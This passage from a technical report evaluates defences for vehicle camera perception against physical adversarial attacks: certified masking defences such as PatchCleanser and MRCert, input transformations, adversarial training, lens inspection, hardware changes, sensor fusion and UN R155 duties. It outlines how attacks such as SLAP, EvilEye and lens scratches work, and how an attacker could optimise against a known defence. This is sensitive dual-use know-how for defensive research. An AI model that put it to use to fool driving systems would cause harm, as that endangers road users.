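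SentiNet also made no difference to EvilEye, the display in front of the lens, at light levels up to 600 lux. Han and colleagues report that the attack's success rate against their ResNet-50 classifier stayed at 100%. SentiNet reduced the success rate from 92.7% to 87.0% at 1,500 lux and from 88.7% to 67.5% at 3,000 lux. They suspect that SentiNet has limited effect because no single dot or cluster of dots has enough influence to stand out. They don't explain why SentiNet did better in bright light. Perhaps daylight washed out the fainter dots, so a few strong ones had most of the influence on the classifier.

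### Two rounds of masking

If an attack depends on a small patch, the defender can also cover the patch up. The difficulty is that the defender doesn't know where it is. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solved this by trying masks all over the image. To be sure that at least one mask covers the whole patch, the masks need a width of

m = p + s − 1

where p is the largest patch width the defender expects and s is the distance between neighbouring masks. For a five-pixel patch on a picture of a sign 32 pixels wide, masks nine pixels wide and at most five pixels apart fit in six positions across and six down, or 36 in all.

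In the first round, the classifier labels the image once with each mask. If all 36 labels agree, PatchCleanser returns that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and tries every mask as a second one alongside it. It accepts the minority label only if no second mask changes it. If it accepts none, it returns the majority label.

Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign. In the first round, the classifier outputs "speed limit" with 34 masks and something else with two.

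| First mask | Label | Labels with each second mask added | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the sticker | Stop | Stop all 36 times | Accept |
| Leaves the sticker visible | Yield | Yield 35 times, stop once | Reject |

PatchCleanser comes with a guarantee. If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every pair of masks, the defence will also label it correctly after an attacker adds any single patch up to the expected size. With 36 masks, that means checking 666 combinations, including each mask on its own. The proof rules out the three ways in which PatchCleanser could return a wrong label:

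- The first-round labels can't all agree on a wrong label, because one mask covers the patch and gives the right one.
- A wrong minority label can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right label.
- A wrong majority label can't win by default, because the mask that covers the patch gives the right label under every second mask, so PatchCleanser would already have accepted it.

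The guarantee holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and the defence. But the check requires a clean image and its true label, so it can't confirm that the guarantee holds for a particular image taken on the road. Researchers instead report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the guarantee holds.

On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Xiang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Accuracy on clean images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same type of model without the defence. Earlier certified defences mostly used models that classify small parts of an image separately, and the best of them labelled about 55% of clean images correctly.

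PatchCleanser's main drawback is that it is slow. It took 0.67 seconds per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels about nine metres in that time. With fewer, larger masks it took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

### What counts as a patch

The defender has to choose in advance the largest patch size to defend against. Setting this limit too high lowers certified accuracy, and the guarantee doesn't cover patches that exceed it. Certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the image and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of it. Splitting a patch helps the attacker. On 500 test images, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the image and 45.8% against two patches covering 1% each.

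A 10 cm square sticker covers about 2% of a picture cropped to a 75 cm sign, so it would just fit within a 2% limit. Many published attacks cover more, including the black rectangle in the universal sticker tests and the infrared laser's reflection.

An overlay across the whole lens breaks the assumption that a mask of practical size can cover the perturbation. Even a tiny dot on a lens can blur into a spot several times wider than a distant sign. Every masked version of the cropped sign still contains the overlay, so the proof fails because it requires one clean version. A mask big enough to remove the overlay would also remove the sign. The same is true of EvilEye's dots, SLAP's projection and the blur that sound causes in a stabilised camera.

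Xiang and colleagues extended their masks to any rectangle that covers up to 1% of the image, so the guarantee could still cover one thin stripe from a rolling shutter. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, a stripe across the full width could be at most two rows high. Published stripe attacks use thicker stripes or many of them.

### Certified accuracy on road signs

Traffic signs are harder to protect than ordinary photographs, because a mask large enough to cover a patch can also hide the digits or symbol in the middle of the sign. Saxena, Verma and colleagues measured this on German signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). With a small classifier, a mask near the border caused errors in about 3% of images, and a mask over the centre caused errors in 50% to 59%. The PatchCleanser defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit images,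 because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits.

They then trained the classifier on pictures with two masks in place, choosing central masks more often. This taught it to use whatever remained visible. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 and a patch covering 2.4% of the image.

| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy with a patch | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
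| None | 99.2% | 76.6% | – |
| PatchCleanser, normal training | 96.1% | 74.6% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, training with masks | 93.7% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

Saxena and colleagues report a 2.4-point loss in clean accuracy between the two versions of PatchCleanser. Compared with no defence, the loss is 5.5 points, with the error rate on ordinary signs rising from 0.8% to 6.3%.

If all errors are equally harmful, the defence helps only when more than about 38% of signs carry patches like those in the test. Those patches were fairly weak because the attacker placed them at random. Against an attacker who could fool the undefended model every time, the threshold would fall to about 8%. Both figures are far above any plausible share of tampered signs, so the defence makes sense only if an error caused by an attacker is much more harmful than an ordinary one.

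The patches in the middle column were digital, and Saxena and colleagues designed them against the undefended model. The certified accuracy doesn't have this weakness because it covers every patch of the permitted size, including those designed against the defence.

### The strongest recent results

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a single round of masks, placed so that each possible patch lies under exactly k of them. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. This is much faster than PatchCleanser, because the number of checks grows with the number of masks instead of its square. Xiang and colleagues gave PatchCleanser a second round because an attacker can also manipulate the minority labels, so CertMask's guarantee depends on its counting rule preventing this. CertMask also requires a known patch size.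 On standard photograph datasets, Lyu, Lin and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's, with clean accuracy nearly identical to an undefended model's.

Another recent advance concerns what a defence can guarantee about an image that may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser can't certify an image if a patch in it has fooled the classifier. The mask that covers the patch restores the true label, so the masked versions receive different labels and the check fails. PatchCleanser may still return the right label, but the car can't verify it.

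Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *MRCert* by testing combinations of up to four masks. They compared MRCert with PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, and with VOT, which combines the model's predictions for many partial views of the image. The table gives the ImageNet results for a patch covering 2% of the image. The last column is the share of images for which the defence guarantees that every patched version also gets a certificate.

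| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy | Certificate survives a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| VOT | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

MRCert has almost the same clean accuracy as PatchCURE, but its ordinary certified accuracy is about 14 points lower. In a test on 500 patched images, MRCert issued a correct certificate for 24.8% of the images in which the patch had fooled the model, while PatchCURE issued none. PatchCURE recovered the right label more often, in 62.2% of cases compared with 49.0% for MRCert. Certifying the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set took MRCert 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

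A defence can certify more images if it guarantees only that an attack will raise an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy of 70.1% and 73.6% on ImageNet with two types of model, again for a 2% patch. But Xiang and colleagues point out that an attacker can make such a system raise alarms constantly. This may be enough for an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign, because the car would not classify the sign.

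All these figures are for classifiers that give each image one label. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give several labels, which is closer to what a street scene requires.

### Altering the image before classification

Input transformations rely on the perturbation being fragile, whatever its size. A small change to the image should then break the attack but leave the object recognisable. One version randomly resizes the image and pads its edges, so the pattern reaches the model at an unexpected size and position.

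Random resizing does little to stop patterns designed with expectation over transformation, because they already have to work at many sizes and positions. At 120 lux, it lowered SLAP's success rate against the German classifier only from 99.96% to 99.55%. At 600 lux, it raised the rate from 12.8% to 51.4%. Lovisotto and colleagues explain that the classifier had seen too little variety in training, so the resizing itself caused errors.

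Another defence is to reduce the colour depth. Suppose it allows only four brightness levels (0, 85, 170 and 255) and rounds each pixel to the nearest. A pixel whose original value is 100 becomes 85. If an attack raises the pixel to 110, it still becomes 85 and the perturbation disappears. If the attack raises it to 140, it becomes 170, so a change of 40 grows to 85. Rounding therefore removes faint perturbations but can strengthen the bold ones that physical attackers usually choose.

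Han and colleagues tested both methods, and a form of training described below, against EvilEye. The table gives the share of frames that the ResNet-50 classifier mislabelled.

| Ambient light | No defence | Random resizing | Reduced colour depth | Training on occlusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 98.5% | 94.1% | 100% |
| 180 lux | 100% | 98.3% | 59.2% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 100% | 90.5% | 84.1% | 100% |
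| 600 lux | 100% | 95.8% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| 1,500 lux | 92.7% | 92.2% | 28.3% | 26.1% |
| 3,000 lux | 88.7% | 91.4% | 86.8% | 34.3% |

With reduced colour depth, the attack's success rate was 28.3% at 1,500 lux but 86.8% at 3,000 lux, even though the undefended attack was weaker at 3,000 lux. Rounding can produce such jumps because a small change in lighting moves many pixels across a threshold at once. Han and colleagues report only the best setting at each light level, which a real defender would have to know in advance. The method worked only with very few brightness levels, which also removes detail from ordinary signs.

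### Training on attacks

Adversarial training assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones the model has practised on. At each step, the trainer perturbs the training images to mislead the current model, then adjusts the model to label them correctly anyway. Lovisotto and colleagues used the simple version, which minimises

E[ J(x) + w · J(x + ε · sign(∇J(x))) ]

Here J(x) is the model's error on image x, and the gradient ∇J(x) gives the direction to change each pixel to increase that error. The trainer moves every pixel by ε in that direction, as in the "fast" method that Kurakin and colleagues used to make images they then printed and photographed. The weight w sets how much the perturbed images count.

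This was the most effective defence against SLAP. The table gives the share of frames in which each classifier missed the stop sign.

| Ambient light | American classifier, original | American, adversarially trained | German classifier, original | German, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 0.1% | 99.96% | 20.2% |
| 300 lux | 99.8% | 0% | 56.5% | 48.2% |
| 600 lux | 69.1% | 0.04% | 12.8% | 10.9% |

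The defence lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 95.9% to 95.55% for the American classifier and from 98.47% to 98.08% for the German one.

However, Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they tested an adaptive defender, not an adaptive attacker. They projected patterns they had designed for the original classifiers, so the test partly measures whether those patterns transfer to a new model. Their appendix suggests that poor transfer explains most of the benefit. The same patterns appear to have fooled classifiers retrained from scratch without adversarial examples in 0% of frames. By that comparison, adversarial training made the German classifier more vulnerable than ordinary retraining did.

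The occlusion training in the EvilEye tests follows a method by Wu and colleagues for resisting stickers, which trains the model on attacks that cover part of the image. It cut EvilEye's success rate to 26.1% at 1,500 lux but had no effect at 300 lux or below. Han and colleagues suggest that the training is limited because a sticker replaces what is behind it, while EvilEye's display adds light on top. They don't report the retrained model's accuracy on clean signs, so it is unknown whether the training lowered it.

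### Attackers who know the defence

Only the certified results cover an attacker who designs a pattern to beat the defence.

| Test | Did the attacker design for the defence? |
|---|---|
| SentiNet against SLAP and EvilEye | No |
| Random resizing against SLAP and EvilEye | Not deliberately, but the patterns already had to work at many sizes |
| Reduced colour depth against EvilEye | No |
| Adversarial training against SLAP | No, patterns made for the original models |
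| Occlusion training against EvilEye | None reported |
| Certified accuracy of masking defences | Yes, covers every patch within the size limit |

An attacker who knows the defence would include it in the optimisation. If x′ is the image with the pattern in it and D is the change that the defence makes to an image, the attacker looks for the pattern that most often makes the model f wrong on D(x′) instead of on x′. For random resizing, the attacker averages over one more source of variation. Rounding is harder to attack because a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the attacker needs an approximate gradient or a search that uses only the model's outputs. Against a retrained model, the attacker repeats the original procedure with the new model, or with a similar one if the new model is secret.

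An attacker who knows about the defence can still use the old pattern, so EvilEye's 26.1% success rate at 1,500 lux is the least such an attacker could expect under the same conditions. At 120 lux, the old pattern still fooled the retrained classifier in every frame, so the attacker wouldn't need to know about the defence.

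## Defences in the camera and the wider system

The defences in the previous section work on a finished image. In tests by He and colleagues, three defences of this kind were not enough against SLASH, their lens-scratch attack. Removing flare reduced the errors in estimated distance but risked removing real parts of the scene. General image enhancement left some of the effect and could amplify it. Training a model on attacked images stopped helping once the researchers redesigned the scratches for the retrained model. They conclude that a defence probably has to inspect the optical path. A defender can also change how the camera records, or compare its images with other evidence.

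### Does the mark move with the scene?

When a camera turns, everything in the scene moves across the image, but a mark on the lens stays where it is. A car can use this to work out where a suspicious pattern comes from:

1. Record a series of frames while the car turns.
2. Calculate from the car's motion sensors how far the scene should shift between frames.
3. Measure how far the pattern shifted.
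4. If the pattern moved with the scene, look for the cause in the scene. If it stayed put, look at the camera.

For example, if a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by five degrees, distant objects shift by about 87 pixels.

| Pattern | Shift in the image | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a distant sign | 87 pixels, with the sign | Scene |
| Dot on the lens | None | Camera |
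| Lens ghost, half as far from the centre as the light that causes it | 44 pixels the opposite way | Camera, and a light outside |

The turn is necessary because, on a straight road, a patch on the back of a car that keeps its distance stays in one place in the image, as a mark on the lens would. A fixed security camera never turns, so its software has to wait for something to pass behind the pattern.

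Software can also search for faint marks without knowing what they look like, by recording each pixel's average brightness and how much it varies over many frames. If an overlay lets through a fraction m of the scene's light and adds a steady amount V, then

average = m × average of the scene + V

variation = m × variation of the scene

Suppose a pixel normally averages 100 and varies by 40. Behind a dot with m = 0.7 and V = 25, it averages 95 and varies by 28. The average falls by only 5% but the variation falls by 30%, so software can detect a dot that barely changes the brightness by measuring variation. Some parts of the image, such as the sky, normally vary less than others, so the software should compare each pixel with that pixel's own record from when the camera was new.

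Averaging frames over a long period works best against stickers on the lens, which affect every frame. EvilEye's display adds its pattern only near signs. If it adds 40 units in 5% of frames, the long-term average rises by only 2 units. Averaging only the frames near signs would make the pattern clearer, but those frames show similar scenes, so the pattern would be harder to separate from the background.

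### Streaks that follow the headlights

Scratches weaken both tests because the streaks they cause appear only in bright light and move with the light source. A simple version of the test would therefore attribute the streaks to the scene.

A turn gives a better clue that a streak comes from a scratch. In the earlier example, the scratch's line lies 800 pixels from the left edge of the image. If a turn moves a headlight from 760 to 673 pixels, the streak stays on the line but fades from 92% to 45% of its full strength. An object in the scene would have moved sideways, and a dot on the lens would not have faded.

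Software could also detect a scratch by comparing streaks from many vehicles, because streaks from one scratch share a direction and line up in the image. He and colleagues did not test this as a defence. The comparison would not distinguish an attack from ordinary wear, but the owner should replace the cover in either case. The larger problem is that the car must first record many streaks, any of which could already have caused an error.

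### Inspecting the lens

Some cars already check for obstructions and switch off automatic steering when they find one. An obstruction detector can look for areas that stay dark, blurred or low in contrast, which works for mud and opaque stickers. Translucent marks are harder to detect. In the earlier example, a one-millimetre dot blocked only 11% of the light at its centre, and a threshold low enough to catch it might also react to dust or drizzle. Each false alarm would switch off automatic steering unnecessarily. An attacker who only wants to disable automatic steering could trigger the detector by putting mud on the camera.

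A mechanic can run more demanding tests on a camera than a car can run while moving. Three simple test targets would be enough to check for most fixed changes to the camera's optics.

| Target in front of the camera | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Plain, evenly lit panel | Stickers, coloured films, the glass of a display |
| Chart of known size at a known distance | An extra lens |
| Small bright lamp, moved across the view | Scratches |

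If an extra lens made a car 20 metres away appear to be 22 metres away, it would also make the chart look about 9% too small. The lamp matters because a scratch is hard to notice without the right angle and lighting, as He and colleagues point out.

Inspection costs little but happens rarely. If a mechanic checks the camera once a year and an attacker tampers with it at a random time, the change stays in place for six months on average. Inspecting the lens also does not protect against stickers on signs or light from the roadside.

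### Filters, readout and shielding

Changes to the hardware can remove the effect that an attack depends on, but each one addresses only a few attacks.

| Change to the camera | Attacks it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared filter | Infrared lasers, lamps and projections | Poorer night vision | Infrared LEDs had no effect on a camera in one experiment |
| Exposing all rows at once | Stripes from flickering light | A different, often dearer sensor | One such camera showed no stripes in tests by Köhler and colleagues |
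| Randomised frame timing | Stripes aimed at particular rows, perhaps FLASH | Less regular frames | Proposed against FLASH but not tested |
| Metal shielding | Electromagnetic interference | Weight, space and design work | Indirect: GhostShot's results came from cameras without housings |

All four defences mainly address dynamic attacks. None stops a printed patch that works on its own, but a sensor that exposes all its rows at once would disable L-HAWK, because its patch needs a laser stripe to activate it.

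A filter that passes 1% of infrared light forces an attacker to use 100 times as much light for the same effect. Sato and colleagues attacked cameras without such filters, so *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, is too general in saying that automotive cameras have filters that block wavelengths above roughly 700 nanometres. Adding a filter reduces night vision on every drive, although most drivers will never face the attack it prevents. The filter also has no effect on visible light.

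Randomised timing would hinder an attacker who has to hit particular rows. In the earlier example of a green stripe over a red traffic light, the stripe had to start within a range of about 40 rows, or 1.6 milliseconds. If the camera shifted the start of each frame randomly within an eight-millisecond range, even a perfectly timed laser would cover the light in only 20% of frames. But if the attacker needed to cover the light only once in 20 frames, the laser would still succeed 99% of the time. Random timing would not weaken the stripes that Köhler and colleagues used, because these already landed at random heights. GhostStripe's more precise version detects when each frame begins, so it might be able to follow the shifts.

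Domeke and colleagues suggest similar shifts against FLASH, their pulsed-light attack, so that the pulses do not overlap the exposures in the same way each time. They warn that this requires changes to the camera's driver or firmware and could disrupt software that expects regular frames. The shifts may also help less against FLASH than against a stripe, because FLASH does not depend on exact timing.

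Metal shielding around the electronics weakens interference before it reaches the signal path, but the lens and cables still need openings. Shielding does not stop sound, so a stabilised camera needs other protection, such as padding around its motion sensor or a second sensor elsewhere in the car. In the earlier acoustic attack, the camera's sensor showed a turn of 29 degrees per second. A car turning that fast would go round a right-angled corner in about three seconds, and its other motion sensors would detect the turn. If those sensors detected no turn, the camera could switch off its stabiliser.

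### Leaving out a corrupted exposure

FLASH works because a camera merges several exposures as if the lighting had stayed the same. Domeke and colleagues propose a filter that checks for lighting changes before the merge. It compares the brightness of each exposure with that of clean or recent exposures and leaves out any that differ too much.

In the earlier example with exposures of 1, 4 and 16 milliseconds, the pulse brightens only the longest one. The filter would drop that exposure and merge the other two. The brightness would then be right, but dark areas would look grainier because the four-millisecond exposure collects a quarter as much light as the one it replaces, which doubles the shot noise relative to the signal.

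In tests on simulated night scenes, the filter found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean exposures. It cut the median deviation from normal brightness from 60.46% to 12.60%.

The perfect detection rate comes from easy tests, in which Domeke and colleagues corrupted only the longest of three exposures. The filter can reject only one exposure, so it could not fully repair an image with two corrupted ones. Sudden but harmless changes in lighting might also trigger the filter. The researchers ran the tests with their own image-processing software because commercial cameras don't give outsiders access to the separate exposures.

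The prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, but a camera recording 30 frames a second produces a new frame every 33 milliseconds. Domeke and colleagues had not optimised the code, so a version built into a camera could be much faster.

Newer sensors can avoid the problem by recording bright and dark areas at the same moment instead of in successive exposures, and Domeke and colleagues do not expect FLASH to transfer to them directly. Existing cameras would need new hardware to gain this protection. Turning off high dynamic range is cheaper where the camera allows it, but the owner would see less at night and against bright backgrounds.

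### Comparing frames over time

A defence can check whether an object moves and changes size in a video as a real one would. A sign 0.75 metres wide should grow from 25 to 37.5 pixels wide in the image as the example camera approaches from 30 metres to 20. A false sign inside a lens ghost would not grow in the same way. A phantom on a billboard would pass this test, because the billboard is a real surface and gets larger in the image as the car approaches.

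Software can also require an object to appear in several frames before the car reacts. This makes a brief phantom less useful but helps an attacker who wants to hide a sign. The table uses the earlier example of 20 independent chances to detect a sign.

| Rule for accepting a sign | Appearing attack, 10% at each chance | Hiding attack, 90% at each chance |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 88% | 12% |
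| Three detections in a row | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The first rule nearly always accepts the false sign, and the second nearly always misses the real one. The trade-off is probably less extreme in practice because neighbouring frames are not independent, but a stricter rule still can't reduce both risks at once. A designer has to decide which mistake is worse, and the answer may differ between a stop sign and a pedestrian.

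### Other cameras and maps

A second camera with an overlapping view can also help locate an attack, because a sticker on a sign appears in both images while a sticker on one lens appears in only one. Comparing the images can reveal a problem but not always which camera to trust, so the car needs a third source or a cautious fallback.

A second camera helps only if the software checks whether the two images agree. A scratched cover on one lens fooled the commercial stereo camera that He and colleagues tested, even though the other lens was clean. Light from the roadside may also reach both lenses if they are close together.

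Two views can also expose some attacks on objects, because they reveal an object's shape. In the earlier example of a car drawn on the road, the drawing's near edge is 8 metres from the camera and its far edge is 24 metres away. With lenses 12 centimetres apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the near edge shifts by 15 pixels between the two images and the far edge by 5. The top and bottom of a real, upright car would both shift by about 15. This check would not catch a false stop sign printed on a board, because the board is upright too.

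Maps help against hiding attacks because they can list signs that the camera misses. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign from the camera in 60% of encounters, and the map lacks 5% of stop signs. If the two failures are independent, a car that stops when either the camera or the map shows a sign misses only 3% of them, but it still stops at every false sign that the camera detects. A car that stops only when both show a sign would reject most false signs but miss 62% of the real ones.

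Roadworks and new signs make maps unreliable, and an attacker can interfere with the GPS signal that tells the car where it is on the map. Even so, comparison with a GPS route helped keep cars on course in simulated tests by Wong and colleagues.

### Radar and lidar

Radar and lidar measure distance without using the camera's lens or image sensor, so stickers, scratches and flickering light at the camera do not affect their measurements. These sensors can confirm that an obstacle exists, or show that a projected pedestrian has no depth. They help much less with signs. Domeke and colleagues say that lane markings, the content of signs and the colour of traffic lights may be impossible to recover without a camera.

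Some cars have neither lidar nor radar. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, give Tesla's driving systems as an example, which deliberately leave out both and use several cameras instead.

When a car has more than one type of sensor, the effect of an attack depends on how the car's software combines their data. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 study tested attacks on both the camera and the radar in five research models that combine the two. They altered one sensor's data at a time, using recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. The table shows how performance changed for CRN, which detects objects, and Cam&mmWave, which estimates distance.

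| Simulated attack | CRN's average precision | Cam&mmWave's mean depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, mildest vertical blur tested | −14% | +251% |
| Camera, strongest vertical blur tested | −25% | +412% |
| Radar, distances wrong by 200% | −8% | +13% |
| Radar, 70% of points removed | −3% | +3% |
| Radar, 50% more points, all false | −7% | +2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models resist radar attacks much better than camera attacks. Their results also show why radar gives so little protection. If removing 70% of the radar points barely affects a model, it must rely little on radar, so accurate radar can do little to correct a bad image.

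This is partly because the detectors usually look for objects in the image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. This discards many false radar points, but if blur hides a real car from the camera, the model may discard that car's radar echo too.

Blur and missing radar points have no common scale, so the figures don't show that cameras are easier to attack. All the attacks were digital, and commercial systems may combine their sensors differently. Zhou and colleagues recommend that future systems estimate how reliable each sensor is, check the sensors against each other, and adjust each sensor's weight, but they did not test such a system.

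Domeke and colleagues warn that a car's software may go on accepting corrupted images as long as the camera's data arrives in the right format and triggers no error signal. A useful check therefore has to examine what the images contain, as well as whether the camera is still sending them.

### Fusion as a point of attack

Khan and colleagues argue that combining sensors (fusion) adds a new point of attack. The software needs rules for settling disagreements between sensors, and an attacker who knows those rules can try to satisfy them. If false evidence from two sensors matches, the car may become more confident in an object that isn't there.

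The review covers 48 studies from 2019 to 2025. Only seven studied attacks on systems that combine sensors, but 16 proposed such sensor fusion as a defence. The reviewers found no experimental evidence in those papers that fusion could handle the weakness each had identified. The camera-radar results support this criticism, since the radar did little to correct the image.

The reviewers' own demonstration is less convincing. They pasted pictures of pedestrians into road scenes and added matching points to the lidar data, to imitate an attack with an infrared laser and false lidar signals. In their example, the detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car farther away. They give no success rate and no comparison with an attack on one sensor alone. They call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere they list it among methods that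 use only lidar. If they used the ordinary lidar-only version, the altered picture had no effect.

To fool a car that combines a camera with a second sensor, the attacker would have to create both false signals in the same place, within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other, and keep a clear line of sight to the car. Against a car with only a camera, the false picture alone might be enough. So even if the attack works as described, it doesn't show that a car is safer with fewer sensors. Fusion makes an attack harder, but a second sensor adds little unless the software acts on disagreement between the two.

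### What vehicle rules require

The main international rules on vehicle cybersecurity are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe. Before a manufacturer can get approval for a type of vehicle under the regulation, it has to:

- carry out an exhaustive assessment of the risks, including those from outside systems that interact with the vehicle
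- protect the vehicle against those risks with measures in proportion to them
- test whether the measures work
- enable the vehicle to detect and prevent attacks, and provide data for investigating them

The approval authority must also test a vehicle, and it must refuse approval if the manufacturer's risk assessment or testing is inadequate. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for new attacks and report at least once a year on what it finds and whether its protections still work.

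These duties are broad enough to cover attacks on cameras. The regulation defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A laser aimed at an image sensor or a coil held against a camera easily fits that definition. A sticker on a stop sign is a harder case because it doesn't touch the vehicle. But the manufacturer also has to consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the threats the regulation lists, and the possible effects it has to consider include harm to the vehicle's safe operation. A manufacturer that knows of the published attacks would struggle to justify leaving them out of its assessment.

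In June 2023, countries applying UN R155 adopted an amendment to improve the regulation's explanations and examples of spoofing threats, according to *UN R155* (2023), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Spoofing means passing off false information as genuine.

The main text sets no minimum success rate for a camera under attack and doesn't require any of the defences described above. A manufacturer could judge the risk from lens scratches to be small and choose a modest measure such as a yearly inspection. The approval authority would then have to decide whether the measure was proportionate.

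The duty to provide data for investigations could matter most for projected phantoms, which leave nothing at the scene. But the main text doesn't require cars to save their camera images, and without them an investigator might find only a record of sudden braking. The regulation applies only to vehicles, so it places no duties on makers of phones or security cameras.
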